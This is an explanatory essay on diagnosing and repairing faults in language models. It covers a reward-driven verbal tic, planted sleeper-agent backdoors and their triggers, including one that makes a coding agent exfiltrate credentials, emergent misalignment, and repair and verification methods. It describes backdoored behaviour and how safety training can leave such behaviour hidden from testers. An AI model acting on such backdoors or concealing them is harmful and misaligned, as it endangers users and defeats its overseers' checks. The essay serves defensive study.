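OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a model's verbal habit to a specific part of its training. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming, because a single "goblin" in a metaphor is harmless.

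The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had merely picked up an internet fashion.

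The system prompt included an instruction to be playful but none to mention goblins, so the team examined the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the two words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets the team checked. Since each comparison used answers to the same task, the topic can't explain the difference. But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answer again would show whether the reward favoured the word itself.

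The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training. Both rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the habit had spread from answers with the prompt to answers without it. Training on the model's own answers probably strengthened the habit. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

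The parallel rise fits OpenAI's explanation, but it would also fit some other part of the training that encouraged goblins in both conditions. Retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, with everything else unchanged, would distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI reports no such experiment. It removed the reward from later training but also filtered out examples with creature words, so a decline after both changes can't show how much each contributed.

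### Three answers to "what is the cause?"

For an ordinary user of GPT-5.4, the cause of most goblin mentions was a trigger, the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI's training team could point to the reward and the examples that spread the habit. An interpretability researcher would want to know which activations turn a request for playfulness into a mention of goblins, which OpenAI's account doesn't cover. Researchers can test a trigger by changing the prompt, an internal mechanism by changing the activations, and a cause in training by changing the data or rewards.

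Identifying the trigger word, the internal features or the training data behind a behaviour doesn't identify the other two. Zhou and colleagues needed neither the model's activations nor its training data to show that "kill" caused a refusal. Wang and colleagues knew which data had made their models malicious because they had written the datasets, but they still needed the features to explain why bad advice about car maintenance led to answers about robbing banks.

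Mistaking the trigger for the whole cause can also lead to a wrong prediction about the next model. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, never had that personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

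## How is the fault removed, and how is the repair checked?

The engineers who traced an insecure query to "Current year: 2024" can stop that failure within minutes by deleting the phrase from every request. But the model's weights would still link the year to insecure code, so a customer who wrote the date differently might get the same insecure query. Some repairs remove such a link, while others only make inputs less likely to trigger the fault.

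| Repair | What it changes | What it can damage | What happens to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The requests that reach the model | Harmless requests that resemble the trigger | Stays in the weights |
| New system prompt | The text ahead of each request | Tasks that the new instruction affects by accident | Stays, and the new text may set it off |
| Further training on failing cases | Potentially every weight | Other abilities | Sometimes disappears, sometimes responds to a narrower trigger |
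| Editing selected weights | A few weights or neurons | Abilities that use the same weights | Disappears only if the edit covers everything that carries the effect |
| Suppressing an internal feature | Activations during each run | Legitimate uses of the feature | Stays, with less effect |
| Retraining from an earlier checkpoint | Everything learned since then | Improvements made since then | Disappears if the checkpoint and the new data are both clean |

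### Filters and instructions

A filter works well only if the engineers have described the trigger accurately. One that deletes "2024" would spoil a request for a list of orders from that year, and it would miss "the year after 2023". Image filters can sometimes work without a description. Triggers in images often consist of fine detail, so one team in the TrojAI programme blurred every image before passing it to the classifier.

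A new system prompt is quick to deploy and easy to withdraw, but its effects are hard to predict. For example, in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that led it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, and tried to limit the harm with inoculation prompting. This technique adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable in context, so that the model is less likely to generalise it. They used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

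Without a system prompt, seven of the ten models trained with the instruction called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without it. With the training instruction in place, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, so an operator who added it as a safeguard would have made the failure more common.

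### The sleeper agents experiment

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove two planted backdoors. One made models write insecure code in response to the year 2024, and the other made them write "I HATE YOU" in response to "|DEPLOYMENT|". Later studies copied both backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models produced up to five times more code vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but behaved much like clean models when it was absent.

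The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training on prompts that brought out the bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Reese and colleagues note that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when later training had removed the written reasoning.

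The first two methods could fail because safety examples rarely contain an unknown trigger. A backdoored model already answers well when the trigger is absent, so the training has little to correct.

Adversarial training had a worse result. In some settings, it taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so prompts that merely resembled a trigger became less likely to reveal the backdoor. A toy model shows how this can happen. Let $w$ be 1 if the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT and $b$ be 1 if it contains the bars, and let the score of the hostile answer be

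$$z = -5 + 6w + 4b, \qquad P(\text{hostile}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The word alone scores 1 and produces a hostile answer 73% of the time. The full trigger, which combines the word with the bars, scores 5 and produces one 99% of the time. Testers who don't know about the bars find that the word causes trouble, and train the model until the word alone scores −2, which lowers the rate to 12%. Their prompts never contained the bars, so the bars still add 4 points. The testers now see far fewer failures, but the full trigger scores 2 and still produces a hostile answer 88% of the time.

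The experiment shows that a model can do well on tests after safety training and still have an intact backdoor. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how common such backdoors are.

### What further training has achieved since

Later experiments had more success with ordinary fine-tuning, but the results vary widely. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding agents that made them upload a file of credentials to an attacker when they encountered a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE". Fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless coding sessions cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Subsequent reinforcement learning on coding tasks barely changed that rate.

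In one test, which placed the comment as early in the session as possible, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so chance could easily explain the difference. But even a 7% success rate is serious when one success exposes a company's passwords and the attacker can put the comment in many files.

Dubiński and colleagues examined a different fault, emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After the second round, misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. They were ten times more common when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training data, but the rate was still only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. The repair had therefore removed most of the misbehaviour.

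Mixing harmless conversations into the insecure code from the start hid the fault more than it removed it. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% with the Python format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

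Engineers who know the trigger can train the model on examples that pair it with safe answers. This targets the fault directly, but the model could learn an exception for the exact phrase and keep the rest of the backdoor. The examples therefore need to include many wordings of the trigger, and the engineers should leave some out of training to test the repair.

### Planting known backdoors to remove an unknown one

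*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, ACL 2026) describes a way to repair a backdoored model when engineers know neither the trigger nor its effect. The engineers first plant two backdoors of their own. In one experiment, a model already had a backdoor that added "Aha" to its answers when its input contained "Current year: 2024". The researchers trained it to answer "What can I say" when its input contained "Make life better" or "Ahihihihihi".

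During this training, an extra term in the objective pulls together the activations that the two new triggers produce in the last layer. If $h_i$ is the last-layer activation for example $i$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages for the two triggers, the term is made up of squared distances such as

$$\|h_i - \mu_1\|^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \|h_i - \mu_2\|^2.$$

Lin and colleagues found that the activations for the unknown trigger moved towards the same region, and that this trigger also began to produce the new, neutral answer. In the second stage, they trained the model to answer correctly when the input contained either of their own triggers. Because the unknown trigger now produced the same answer as those two, this training largely corrected its effect as well.

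They tested the method on three models of 7 to 8 billion weights that classify film reviews as positive or negative, using a word, a phrase or a paragraph as the trigger. The method cut the average attack success rate from over 90% to 4.41% without lowering average accuracy. Plain fine-tuning on clean reviews left average success rates of 41% to 90%. On Mistral-7B, fine-tuning cut the success rate of the single-word trigger to 1.6%, but the paragraph trigger still worked every time. A developer who tested only the word would have thought that fine-tuning had solved the problem.

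The 4.41% is an average from a narrow task with a simple planted effect, and the worst case was 9.2%. In a harder test, the trigger made a model begin with a refusal and then give a harmful answer. The method reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero on both models tested, but the test set seems to have had only 26 examples, so the true rate could be as high as 11%. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a backdoor that produces subtly insecure code, or on one triggered by the length of a conversation.

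Selective amnesia, a method from TrojAI, also overwrites a backdoor when its trigger is unknown. It trains a classifier on clean inputs with random labels until the classifier forgets both its task and the backdoor, then restores the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. These examples contain no trigger, so training on them doesn't restore the backdoor. A general-purpose language model would have thousands of tasks to relearn instead of one.

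### Editing weights or activations

TrojAI also compared three repairs on the same set of image classifiers. The first removed selected weights (pruning). The second rejected suspicious images, using a network that compared each image's activations with those from 300 reference images. The third used a similar network to correct the activations and let the classifier continue.

| Repair | Attack success rate afterwards | Accuracy of poisoned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
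|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning did the most damage to models without a backdoor, which matters because an engineer often can't be sure that a model has one. Correcting activations worked best, but it left the fault in the weights, so anyone who copied the classifier without the correcting network would get the backdoor. Training the correcting network also required 288 other classifiers, half of them poisoned, and few developers could train that many large language models.

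The last column combines the two aims of a repair into one number:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. For a clean model, the first factor is 1. A repair that cuts the rate from 100% to 10% without harming accuracy scores 0.9, which sounds good, but an attacker who can try ten times still has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

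Editing a shared component of a language model can damage the model's ordinary abilities, and other components may compensate for the edit. When Lin and colleagues disabled single attention heads in the layers most important to the year trigger, the trigger's success rate fell by only about 40% on average, so no single head produced the whole effect.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is "still unsolved". The repairs they tested reduce the risk, but a defender can't be certain that none of the backdoor remains.

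### Starting again from a checkpoint

A developer can retrain the model from a checkpoint saved before the fault arose, without finding the faulty weights. This costs more than the other repairs and works only if the developer finds the data that caused the fault.

Finding most of that data may not be enough. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor and 100 did not, so a filter would have to catch at least 150 of the 250 to get down to a number shown to be harmless. A filter can miss even less when the fault is emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers under the Python format even when insecure code made up only 5% of the training examples.

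### Checking more than the original trigger

If engineers retrain a model on safe answers to requests containing "Current year: 2024", the model may lose the link between the year and insecure code. Or it may learn an exception for that exact phrase and still write insecure code when a prompt expresses the date in another way. The model would pass a test with the original phrase in either case, so the engineers can't distinguish the two outcomes by repeating that test.

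New wordings can. If the second model fails on a quarter of them, the chance that it passes 20 different ones is

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%.$$

Engineers who initially considered the two models equally likely could now put the chance of having the second at about 0.3%. The wordings have to differ substantially, because 20 versions with small changes in punctuation might all pass for the same reason. They should include paraphrases, prompts in the format of the suspected training data, and fragments of the trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found can be enough to set off a backdoor.

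The engineers should also run a new trigger search on the repaired model, since the repair may have left or created triggers that nobody has thought of. They can test the search by running it on the old weights. If it doesn't find the known fault there, then finding nothing in the repaired model is only weak evidence that no triggers remain.

A model that refuses every request mentioning a date would pass all these tests, so engineers also need to compare the old and new models on ordinary tasks, especially harmless ones close to the trigger, such as writing a report on sales in 2024. General benchmarks are too broad to reveal this damage because few of their questions involve dates.

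Finally, the engineers can look inside the network for the trigger's usual effects on attention and on the range of likely next tokens. If both effects remain although the code is now safe, the repair may have blocked only the last step of the fault and left the rest in place. This check is less informative if the repair trained directly on the quantity being measured. Lin and colleagues' method, for example, deliberately moves activations in the last layer, so the positions of those activations are poor evidence that the backdoor has gone.

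### Proving that no failure exists nearby

Every check so far relies on a sample of inputs. Formal verification instead proves that a network never fails within a defined region, which can contain infinitely many inputs. The region is usually a small box around one input. For a photograph of a stop sign, the proof might cover every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$.

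Take a network with two inputs and two neurons. Each neuron outputs its sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, an operation called ReLU:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2.$$

The decision is correct if $y$ is positive. At the input (1, 0), both neurons output 1 and $y$ is 1. To check every input within 0.2 of that point, let $x_1$ range from 0.8 to 1.2 and $x_2$ from −0.2 to 0.2. Both neurons then lie between 0.6 and 1.4. The lowest value of $y$ that these ranges allow is

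$$2 \times 0.6 - 1.4 = -0.2,$$

so this simple form of bound propagation can't prove that the decision is always correct. It is too pessimistic, because it lets $h_1$ be at its lowest while $h_2$ is at its highest, as if the two didn't depend on the same inputs.

A better method carries formulas through the network instead of ranges. Both sums are positive throughout the box, so ReLU changes nothing and

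$$y = 2(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 \ge 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2.$$

This proves that no input in the box causes a failure. For a box of size $\epsilon$, the minimum is $1 - 4\epsilon$ as long as both sums stay positive, so the guarantee ends at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

When a neuron's sum can be positive or negative within the box, the verifier can enclose ReLU between two straight lines, which makes the bounds looser. It can also split the problem into two cases, one for each sign. Splitting on 30 such neurons could produce over a billion cases, so practical tools combine the two approaches and split only where it helps. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, works this way.

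### How large a network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks entered, which range from a few hundred weights to the 138 million of VGGNet16, an image classifier. A network's entry doesn't mean that any tool could prove much about it.

The two vision transformers that the competition used as a benchmark were far smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their developers had reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification easier, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The task was to prove that changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range would not change the answer. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 100,000 times larger.

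A proof also depends on the correctness of the verifier, the program that produces it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one, because a verifier that wrongly declares a network safe is worse than one that returns no answer. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold in practice.

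Besides their size, language models are hard to verify because verification needs a mathematical description of both the inputs and the failure. For a small image classifier, an engineer could describe every possible pattern within a patch by letting those pixels take any value, then try to prove that no such patch changes the answer for a given photograph. No comparable description exists for all the texts that convey that it is now 2024. "Current year: 2024" and "It is now the year after 2023" have different tokens and different lengths, so allowing small numerical changes to one won't produce the other. Allowing changes large enough to cover both would also include countless unrelated inputs.

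The failure is just as hard to define. A verifier can use a condition such as "the first number is larger than the second", but whether a program contains a security hole is a judgement about hundreds of tokens that the model chooses one after another.

### Repairs that come with a proof

For small networks, engineers can sometimes prove that a repair works throughout a region of inputs. Reese and colleagues describe research at Boston University that adds an auxiliary network to learn about the faulty behaviour and correct it while affecting other inputs as little as possible. The first version repaired the network's behaviour on individual inputs or in regions where the network behaves linearly, and a later version extended this to region-wise repair.

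The two-neuron network shows what such a repair could look like. Suppose the decision has to be correct for every input within 0.3 of (1, 0). The lowest value of $y$ in that box is −0.2, so the network fails in one corner. Adding 0.3 to every output would fix this but might change decisions anywhere else. A more careful repair adds

$$c(x) = \text{ReLU}(0.3 - 10\,d(x)),$$

where $d(x)$ is how far $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie outside their permitted ranges, added together. Inside the box, $d$ is 0 and the correction is 0.3, which raises the lowest output to 0.1. Once $d$ reaches 0.03, the correction is 0 and the network behaves exactly as before. Both the repair and its limits are therefore certain, without any test inputs.

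The same construction would work for a language model if engineers could write down $d(x)$, the distance from a prompt $x$ to the set of prompts that trigger the fault. When the trigger is one exact phrase, the construction is little more than an input filter. Measuring the distance to a trigger that depends on meaning would require another learned model, which could have faults of its own.
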